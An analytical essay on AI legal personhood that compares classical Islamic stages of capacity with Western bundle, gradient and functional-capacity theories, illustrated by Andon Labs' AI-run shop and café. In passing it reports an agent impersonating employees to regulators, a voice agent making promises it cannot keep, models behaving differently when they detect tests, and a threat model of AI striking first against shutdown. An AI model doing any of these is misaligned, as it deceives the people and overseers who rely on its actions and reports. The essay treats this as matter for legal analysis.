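| A bank's trading program | No | No; the bank counts as having made every trade |
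| A program that represents the bank | Not usually | Only within its authority |
| A bank's subsidiary run by an AI system | Partly; the bank can close it | Yes, if the bank leaves its trades alone |
| Maryam at the age of eight | Yes | No; her guardian must approve most bargains |
| A company with no owner, run by an AI system | Yes | Yes |

Kurki says the subsidiary is only a peculium, because its owner can end the arrangement at any time. The same seems true of Delaware's artificial intelligence company, which would have a single owner. A child's property is different, because her guardian cannot make it his own.

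The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed the company without an owner. He argues that under existing American law, someone could found a company, agree that it must do whatever a program decides, and then resign. A model statute for such companies allows them to exist without members for only ninety days, but Bayern thinks the founder can waive this limit in advance. Kurki accepts that if Bayern is right, the program would be a legal person, though an odd one. He compares it to a slave who gained permanent control of a company and so became a person under the name "Mary Inc.", but still could not marry.

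A company run by an AI system could have rights even if the system had no interests of its own. Kurki imagines an unpopular landowner who wants to develop a district where nobody will deal with him. He sets up a company to promote business there, puts an AI system in charge and gives up control. A customer with a $5,000 debt would owe it to the company, not to the landowner. The AI system holds the right only as the administrator of a purpose that a human chose. If a programming error made it abandon that purpose, Kurki thinks that it would still be a legal person as long as courts enforced its contracts, but that the law would probably be making a moral mistake.

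His theory explains well why an AI system that runs a company need not itself be a legal person. It is less helpful on how much of the bundle is enough for legal personhood. A legislature could use it to choose features one at a time without ever deciding how many are enough.

### Rights as a bargain

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that capable AI systems with their own goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argued for these rights on the grounds of human safety, because if people can switch off or retrain such a system at will, and it could seriously harm them, each side has a reason to strike first.

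Suppose, for example, that peace is worth 3 to each side and open conflict is worth 2. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and leaves the victim with 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2. If the two sides can trade, and trade raises the value of peace to 5, attacking a peaceful partner is worth less than staying at peace. Enforceable contracts and property make trade possible because neither side has to trust the other's goodwill.

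This argument depends on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious. In the example, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The system must also want to buy something, and must not be so powerful that taking is easier than trading. Hoel's worry that small rights lead to larger ones applies here too. Today's agents mostly have no property and pursue their users' goals, so the case for these rights is about future systems.

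*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo and colleagues, also ignores the question of consciousness. It proposes that societies assemble different bundles of rights and responsibilities for different problems. For example, a legislature might make contracts with AI agents workable by creating an identifiable "individual" that courts could sanction, without giving it any of the rights that protect human beings. The paper also treats personhood as a possible problem, because companies can design chatbots to exploit people's habit of treating anything that talks as a person. This approach is sensible for commerce, but if an AI system could suffer, its claim to protection would not depend on whether protecting it solved a governance problem.

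Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) consider that possibility in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They compare three options. The law could keep treating AI systems as objects, create fictional persons for them, as it does for companies, or recognise some of them through legal identity, as it does human beings. A fictional person has only the rights that lawmakers give it, and lawmakers can take those rights away. Legal identity recognises someone who already exists, and brings rights that a state may not remove, such as freedom from slavery. They think treating AI systems as objects is adequate for the systems of 2025. For some advanced future systems they tentatively prefer legal identity, because they think fictional personhood would create as many inconsistencies as it removed.

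### Statutes against AI personhood

Three American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute:

- Idaho, in section 5-346 of its code (2022), denies personhood to AI, along with nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects.
- North Dakota, in House Bill 1361 (2023), excludes much the same things from the legal definition of "person".
- Utah, in House Bill 249 (2024), forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI or to recognise it. The ban also covers animals, plants, land and bodies of water.

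These statutes group AI with things like rivers and animals, which suggests that legislators were at least as worried about those as about AI. Some campaigners wanted Utah to recognise rights for the Great Salt Lake. More recent bills, including the one Oklahoma's House passed, concentrate on AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying or serving as company directors.

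If Kurki is right that personhood is a bundle, these bans may cover less than they seem to. A law against tormenting AI systems would not make them persons. The statutes also would not clearly stop a company run by an AI agent from doing business, because the company would be the legal person. Courts could also disagree about whether a state that forbids AI personhood may still do what the Law-Following AI proposal suggests and place legal duties directly on AI agents.

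Pope Leo XIV has raised a similar concern about responsibility. He told a group of AI scientists on October 30, 2026, that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Albada gives much the same warning about programmers who blame the machine, and Bryson and her colleagues do so without appealing to religion.

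### Comparing the arguments

The two debates are closest on where legal status comes from. In classical Islamic law, God gives every human being a dhimma, the capacity to hold rights, so a ruler cannot create it. The status of an endowment or a company is a convention that people can shape to suit their needs. Alexander, Simon and Pinard distinguish legal identity from fictional personhood in nearly the same way, although they don't ground legal identity in religion. Much of the disagreement within each debate comes from mixing up the two kinds of status. For example, a jurist who says that AI has no dhimma and an Iranian scholar who proposes a fund for it may both be right.

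Both traditions also allow degrees of legal personhood, but they arrange them differently. In the Islamic scheme, nobody can have the capacity to act without first having the capacity to hold rights and duties. A classical jurist could therefore let an AI system act only on behalf of someone else, whose dhimma would carry the resulting debts. The elements of the Western bundle have no fixed order, and Kurki thinks the law could punish an AI system while giving it no rights, as American slave states did with human beings. That precedent is a reason for lawmakers to be careful about separating burdens from protections.

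Classical Islamic jurists defined legal capacity as belonging to humans, but in practice endowments owned property. Similarly, the three American states that exclude AI from legal personhood still recognise companies as legal persons. Chopra and White are right that being human has never been strictly necessary for legal personality. It has been closer to a sufficient condition, because modern law recognises every living human being as a person regardless of ability. Nobody in either debate has shown that present AI systems deserve the same automatic recognition.

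Scholars most often claim more than their theories support when they argue about reason. In the classical Islamic scheme, proving that AI lacks reason would not settle whether it can hold rights. Laukyte makes the opposite leap, from rationality to rights. Keeping a bargain takes much less reasoning ability than deserving blame. For contracts, Saparwadi and colleagues require functional discernment, while Kurki requires that the agent be a reliable trading partner. They arrived separately at almost the same modest requirement, and neither claims that an agent that meets it understands right and wrong.

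## Can graded capacity yield usable criteria for AI agents?

Requiring an AI agent to be a reliable trading partner helps only if someone can check whether it is reliable and then decide what it may do. Several writers have tried to design a graded legal status for AI, but they disagree about what to measure.

### Proposals for a graded status

Kurki's bundle theory of personhood leaves open how many features make a person. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, points out that removing a single right never seems to turn a person into a non-person, just as removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. She prefers to think of personhood as a gradient, like the colours on a screen, which mix red, green and blue in different amounts. The kinds of rights and duties would then matter as well as their number, and an entity could be a person for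 only some purposes. Its rights and duties would depend on what people have it do for them. This proposal is a sketch without thresholds, so a judge could not yet use it to decide a case.

German law already uses a form of graded capacity. Under *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, a human being or an association has legal capacity only where a specific rule provides it. Courts have recognised it in unborn children and in companies that have not completed registration. The legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer has proposed it for AI systems. Its main attraction is that a legislature can add capacities one at a time. If a shop's AI agent became a full legal person, someone would have to justify denying it rights such as holiday pay or free speech. Under partial capacity, the legislature could give it only the power to order stock.

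Partial capacity depends on whether a job requires a power, which is fairly easy to establish, and not on whether the agent would use the power well. Also, the unborn child and the unregistered company are developing toward full capacity, whereas an AI agent is not developing toward any particular status.

Another proposal builds a two-part test from American court decisions. In the 1990 *Cruzan* case, about a woman in a persistent vegetative state, the US Supreme Court reasoned that an incompetent patient cannot make an informed and voluntary choice to refuse treatment. Under the test, an entity therefore qualifies for a particular right if it can understand the right and exercise it of its own accord, and for a duty if it can understand the duty and fulfil it. It counts as able to do these things if some possible and lawful series of steps, such as talking to a lawyer, would make it able,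 because few people understand every clause of a contract they sign. The entity has to prove its own abilities, since otherwise even a cow would have the right to bear arms until someone showed that it did not understand that right.

This is a good test of the capacity to act, but not of standing. An infant can inherit even though she cannot understand or exercise her right to do so. Missouri law, which the Supreme Court upheld, also let someone else refuse treatment for Nancy Cruzan if there was clear proof of what she would have wanted.

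Morales, in *When Machines Break the Law*, wants criminal liability for AI and proposes four criteria:

- Volition: the system's decisions come from what it has learned, and its designers' instructions do not fully determine them.
- Intent: it keeps producing foreseeable harm across many different inputs. No malice is necessary.
- Culpability: its design made the harm easy, for example because the training left out critical safety constraints.
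- Graded autonomy and causation: each contributor, including the AI system, bears liability in proportion to how much it contributed to the harm and how far the harm depended on it.

An auditor could investigate all four criteria without settling what the system experiences, which is an advantage. But volition in this sense is close to unpredictability, and an agent whose behaviour surprises its designers may have less control over itself than a predictable one. Morales's example of intent is software that predicts reoffending and disproportionately flags people from minorities. That is a serious fault, but it is odd to say that a scoring formula intended it. Culpability mostly describes the designers. The scheme would work better for deciding whether a product was defective than whether an AI agent was a criminal.

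Some writers would not make status depend on the agent's abilities. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, defends limited legal personhood as a practical tool for harms that nobody can satisfactorily attribute to a developer, operator or user. *Beyond Personhood* offers some historical support. It traces legal persons from Roman law to companies and rivers, and finds that legal systems often granted personhood more to meet the needs of governance than to recognize moral agency.

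### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

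A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. For larger matters, such as changing the opening hours, Luna asks people at Andon Labs, whom it calls the board. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which also quotes a clerk as saying "It's almost like I'm running the store".

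Luna's first dismissal of a worker is the most informative episode. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, so it only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. Under the two-part test, Luna had the capacity to apply the policy all along, because it could have looked it up.

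Now suppose that an agent much like Luna does four things, and that its owner then decides to get rid of it:

1. A potter offers the shop ten bowls as a gift, and the agent accepts them.
2. A customer tells the agent a sad story, and it sends him $500.
3. The agent signs a three-year lease on a second shop at $7,500 a month.
4. The agent leaves a remote-controlled tap running overnight, and the water ruins $2,000 worth of prints in the gallery next door.
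5. Andon Labs plans to delete the agent along with its memory.

These events are invented, but some have real counterparts. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that an earlier Andon agent ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where journalists persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5. The rent is what Andon Labs pays for the existing shop, though the founders told Good Morning America that they signed the real lease themselves.

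### Three ways of judging the same events

Classical Islamic law would give the agent no dhimma, so the stages of capacity do not apply to it. We can still use them by supposing that a legislature has given the agent a fund in place of a dhimma and made Andon Labs its guardian. The agent knows that selling something transfers it to the buyer, which is Mahmood's sign of discernment. It is less clear that the agent has sound judgment, since the real Luna lost $40,000 in about five months, although many new shops lose money. The agent is therefore closest to the stage of a discerning child.

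If the agent were treated as a discerning child, it could accept the bowls without permission. The $500 gift would be void even if Andon Labs approved it. Hanafi jurists made small exceptions for a child whose guardian had given her general permission to trade. Al-Quduri's textbook treats her like a slave with the same permission, who may give away a little food. The free pins and stickers that Andon Market hands out might fall within this exception, but $500 would not. The lease would need Andon Labs' approval, though a general permission to trade would probably cover it, because merchants rent premises. The fund would pay for the ruined prints, regardless of what the agent understood about taps. The stages don't settle whether the agent may be deleted, because killing a child is forbidden on the ground that she is human, whatever stage she has reached.

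A functional test in the style of the Mental Capacity Act gives different results, though the Act's requirement of an impaired mind or brain must be dropped for this purpose. The agent would easily pass the test in the case of the bowls, because it would have little to understand except whether the potter wants anything in return.

The $500 gift is harder to assess. An unwise choice does not prove incapacity, so the assessor must find out whether the agent could keep the shop's finances in mind while it was reading the story. She could rerun the conversation with a weaker story or a lower bank balance. If the agent pays every persistent customer whatever the balance, it is not weighing the shop's finances. Andon's earlier vending agents failed to see how close they were to bankruptcy, but Luna has a firmer grasp of its money, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.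 An agent like Luna might therefore pass, and the gift would then be valid.

For the lease, the agent has to understand and weigh a commitment of $270,000 when it has $60,000 in the bank. It may do that well but forget the lease a month later. Under the Act, forgetting would not matter, because a person who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide. That rule suits a patient consenting to an operation, which other people carry out, but a tenant has to keep paying for three years.

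The functional test might help in deciding whether the agent is to blame, if the assessor can establish whether it understood that the water would spread. It does not determine who pays for the prints. On deletion, the assessor could ask whether the agent understands what deletion means and write down what it prefers. When a person fails the test, others decide in that person's best interests, but the test cannot show whether an AI agent has any interests.

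The remaining approach makes humans and their companies responsible for everything. This is roughly the European Union's present position. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) explains that the EU treats even the most advanced AI systems as products. Under this approach, the bowls belong to Andon Labs. The lease binds the company if it authorised the agent to sign or led the landlord to think it had. The landlord might point to the shop's website, which describes Andon Market as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique". Similar reasoning applies to the $500, unless the customer lied to get it. Andon Labs pays for the prints if it was careless or if a strict liability rule applies. The company may delete the agent at any time, but it must keep the records as evidence if the gallery is suing.

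| Event | Islamic stages, with a fund | Functional test | Human-only responsibility | Where the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts ten bowls | Valid; the fund owns them | Valid | Valid; Andon Labs owns them | Only on who owns the bowls |
| Gives away $500 | Void, even with approval | Stands if the agent could weigh the cost | Stands if the customer reasonably relied on it | On whether the gift counts |
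| Signs a lease | Valid only with approval | Valid if the agent understood and weighed $270,000 | Binds Andon Labs if it gave, or seemed to give, authority | On whose judgment matters |
| Ruins the prints | The fund pays | No answer on payment; may help with blame | Andon Labs pays if careless or strictly liable | On who pays, and whether fault matters |
| Faces deletion | No answer | Records a preference at most | Andon Labs may delete it | Hardly at all; none protects the agent |

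The Islamic stages are more practical for the landlord than the functional test. Under the functional test, she would have to assess the agent to know whether the lease was valid, and she has no means of doing so. She only has to ask for the guardian's signature under the Islamic stages, which is how the real lease came about.

The Hanafi ban on giving money away is less suitable for a shop. The ban exists because a child cannot protect herself and may have a careless guardian. Andon Labs can protect itself by limiting what the agent may give away, and a free sample is sometimes good business. The ban would also let Andon Labs take the $500 back from a customer who had honestly accepted the money and spent it.

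The agent's fund of $60,000 would easily cover the gallery's prints but not a fire that destroyed the building. Morales's scheme would complicate the claim. If the agent left the tap on and a clerk walked past without turning it off, the damage depended entirely on each of them, so the measure of dependence alone cannot divide the bill. Morales accepts that the measures of contribution and dependence often conflict, and relies on simulations of what would otherwise have happened to quantify both.

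### Abilities that come apart

AI agents lack the even development that makes stages work for children. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Yet the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks.

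Luna is similar. When Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* asked about a job candidate who was five months from giving birth, Luna correctly answered that rejecting her for that reason would be illegal. But it has also repeatedly mistaken the cover of an electrical socket for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Sound knowledge of employment law combined with a failure to recognise a fixture in its own shop doesn't match any stage of childhood.

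The obvious solution is to drop the stages and assess each kind of decision separately, as English law does for adults. An agent could then have the power to order greeting cards but not food. However, it is hard to know which decisions to group together. Human lawyers would group eggs with tinned fish, but an agent may be good at ordering one and bad at ordering the other. Decisions would have to be grouped by the agent's own results, and it would still make some unexpected mistakes. A spending limit would reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody thought to test for, just as the eggs did little harm because they were cheap.

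Separate assessments still measure only ability. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An agent that can write a convincing email in someone else's name might score highly on correspondence.

### Good behaviour during tests

Few children can fake an understanding of money for a whole examination, even though they behave better when adults are watching. An AI agent, however, may be able to recognise a test and act differently in it, as some models have done in experiments. Claude Mythos 5, conversely, mistook real systems for part of an exercise. In either case, the result of an artificial test is a poor guide to what the agent will do at work.

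Luna once gave a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a promised YouTube video, but refused when an NBC reporter proposed a similar deal for a candle, according to RetailWire. One example of each response is not enough to tell whether Luna was more careful with a journalist or its answers differed by chance.

The guardian of an orphan avoids much of this problem by giving the orphan real money to trade with in a real market. An assessor could do the same with an agent by checking a random sample of its ordinary decisions afterwards, without announcing which ones. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its decisions, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 with no serious mistakes is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

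This works for ordering stock because the decisions are frequent, similar and cheap, but not for leases, since no shop signs 300 of them. It also provides little evidence about an agent that behaves well for months while waiting for one valuable opportunity to misbehave. For rare and expensive decisions, there is no good substitute for human approval of each one.

### New versions

If an assessment of an agent's capacity applies only to the version tested, it may be out of date before anyone relies on it. A guardian who finds a girl discerning at seven can assume that she will still be discerning at eight, but a developer may replace an agent's model within a year. The change may be large, as it was between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini in the experiments on goal drift.

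An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Luna told Sherwood News that it had once been too cautious about prices and stock, and that someone at Andon Labs had told it to do the analysis and stop deferring everything. An assessor who tested Luna before that instruction would have described a more cautious manager. It is also not always clear which agent to test. Fortune (2026) describes each Andon business as a lead agent with others under it. Luna speaks to callers through a voice agent called Wren, which promised to phone customers back although the system cannot make outgoing calls.

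Morales proposes a public registry that records each system's versions, operators and audits, along with periodic new audits. With the registry, a court could at least find out which version signed the lease. A regulator could also suspend an agent's powers after any major change to its model, instructions or tools and restore them as it passed the tests again. Such suspensions would be intolerable for a human worker, but they are much less of a burden with software, because a tester can run hundreds of saved cases on a new version in an afternoon. She would need some new cases each time, since the old ones may be in the training data. This approach is weakest for small changes, because a regulator cannot order a new audit every time somebody edits a sentence in the instructions, though one sentence may be enough to alter how the agent spends money.

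### Who gains from the finding

A developer may want an agent to count as capable, because customers will pay more for it and the company can blame the agent instead of itself for mistakes. The same developer may prefer the agent to count as incapable when someone asks whether it has interests of its own, because nobody needs to justify owning or deleting a tool. A company could even make both arguments at once to different audiences.

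Andon Market is a mild example. Its website presents the shop as owned by an AI, though Andon Labs owns all of it. In September the company began offering other businesses the platform its agents run on, so it now has a commercial reason to show that they are competent. To its credit, the company has been open about Luna's failures, and it employs the shop's staff itself so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgment alone.

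Mocanu points out that legislators who decide the status of AI systems will also tend to protect some human interests over others. She argues, for example, that the European Parliament's 2020 resolution favoured companies that operate lower-risk systems by proposing strict liability only for high-risk ones.

It helps to make a finding of capacity less valuable to the company. If Andon Labs owes the gallery the same $2,000 whether or not its agent is capable, proving that the agent is capable does not reduce the company's liability. The company could still gain from wider powers for its agent, so an independent assessor should test the agent at the company's expense. The two-part test would require the agent to prove its own abilities, but in practice the developer holds the records, the model and the money. Quinn reports that Delaware's draft would exempt from disclosure many records that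 companies submit to regulators, which would make outside checks harder.

These measures are less effective for findings on protection, because no liability rule removes a developer's interest in a finding that its product cannot suffer. An outside assessor with full access to the model is probably the best available answer, but would still face the same uncertainty about consciousness as everyone else.

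### Rankings of reason

Schemes that grade reason have a bad record, and Jiwan's ranking is only one example. Lawyers defined partial legal capacity in the 1930s, and Mocanu notes that a distorted form of it was then used to disenfranchise Jews.

AI adds the danger that people will place humans and machines on one scale. An AI agent can already outscore many people on tests of legal knowledge or arithmetic. If legal standing rose with these scores, a woman with dementia would rank below the software that manages her bank account, and her bank might question why it should accept her instructions rather than the software's.

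Defenders of grading can answer that lawmakers may grade AI agents without grading people. Every human being would keep full standing regardless of ability, and the grades would only determine which powers an AI agent received. Partial capacity suits this approach because it starts with no powers and only adds them. Under Mocanu's gradient theory, lawmakers may similarly add or remove many of the elements of personhood but may not deprive human beings of their human rights.

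This answer is right in principle, but a rule on paper may not be enough. Since 1900, Germany's Civil Code had recognised that every human being has legal capacity from birth, but this did not protect German Jews in the 1930s. A sensible precaution is to keep the two kinds of assessment separate in practice as well. An agent's licence could list permitted transactions and spending limits and avoid words such as "reason", "maturity" and "person". People would have little reason to rank human beings against such a list. The licence would also avoid the disability convention committee's objection to judging the inner workings of people's minds, because it would not assess minds.

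### Which parts of the scheme transfer

The distinction between having legal standing and acting legally also works well for AI agents. A legislature can decide who owns the bowls and owes the rent without judging how well the agent thinks. An agent can also trade for a company without owning anything, as Luna does now.

Granting powers by the kind of decision also suits AI agents, because their abilities are so uneven. The Hanafi jurists did this with three classes of transaction and simple rules that outsiders can apply, but AI agents need different classes. For a shop's agent, the price, the length of the commitment and whether it can be undone matter more than whether an act is a gift or a sale. The agent might order stock up to $1,000 alone, need approval above that, and need a human signature for any lease.

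Supervised restriction may be the most useful part. A guardian's approval, a trial with a small sum and the withdrawal of powers after bad results all work whether or not the agent understands the reasons for them. But unlike a person facing interdiction, an AI agent should begin with no powers, and a company that wants it to have some should have to justify each one.

The fixed sequence of stages does not transfer to AI agents, because it relies on abilities that develop together and on age or puberty as a sign of them, and AI agents have neither. Permanent promotion also fails, because an agent should have to prove its discernment again when it gets a new model, whereas Maryam does not have to prove hers again every few months.

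Present AI agents do not have a dhimma as a birthright, because the jurists' reasons for giving one to every human being do not apply to them. A legislature can, for practical reasons, set up a fund that serves some of the same purposes, but a later legislature may abolish it.

Full answerability at the top of the scale does not transfer to AI agents either. It depends on the assumption that someone mature enough to make contracts is also mature enough to be punished for crimes. An agent that had ordered stock without error for a year would have earned a higher spending limit, but its record would not be evidence that it understood why forging a medical certificate is wrong.
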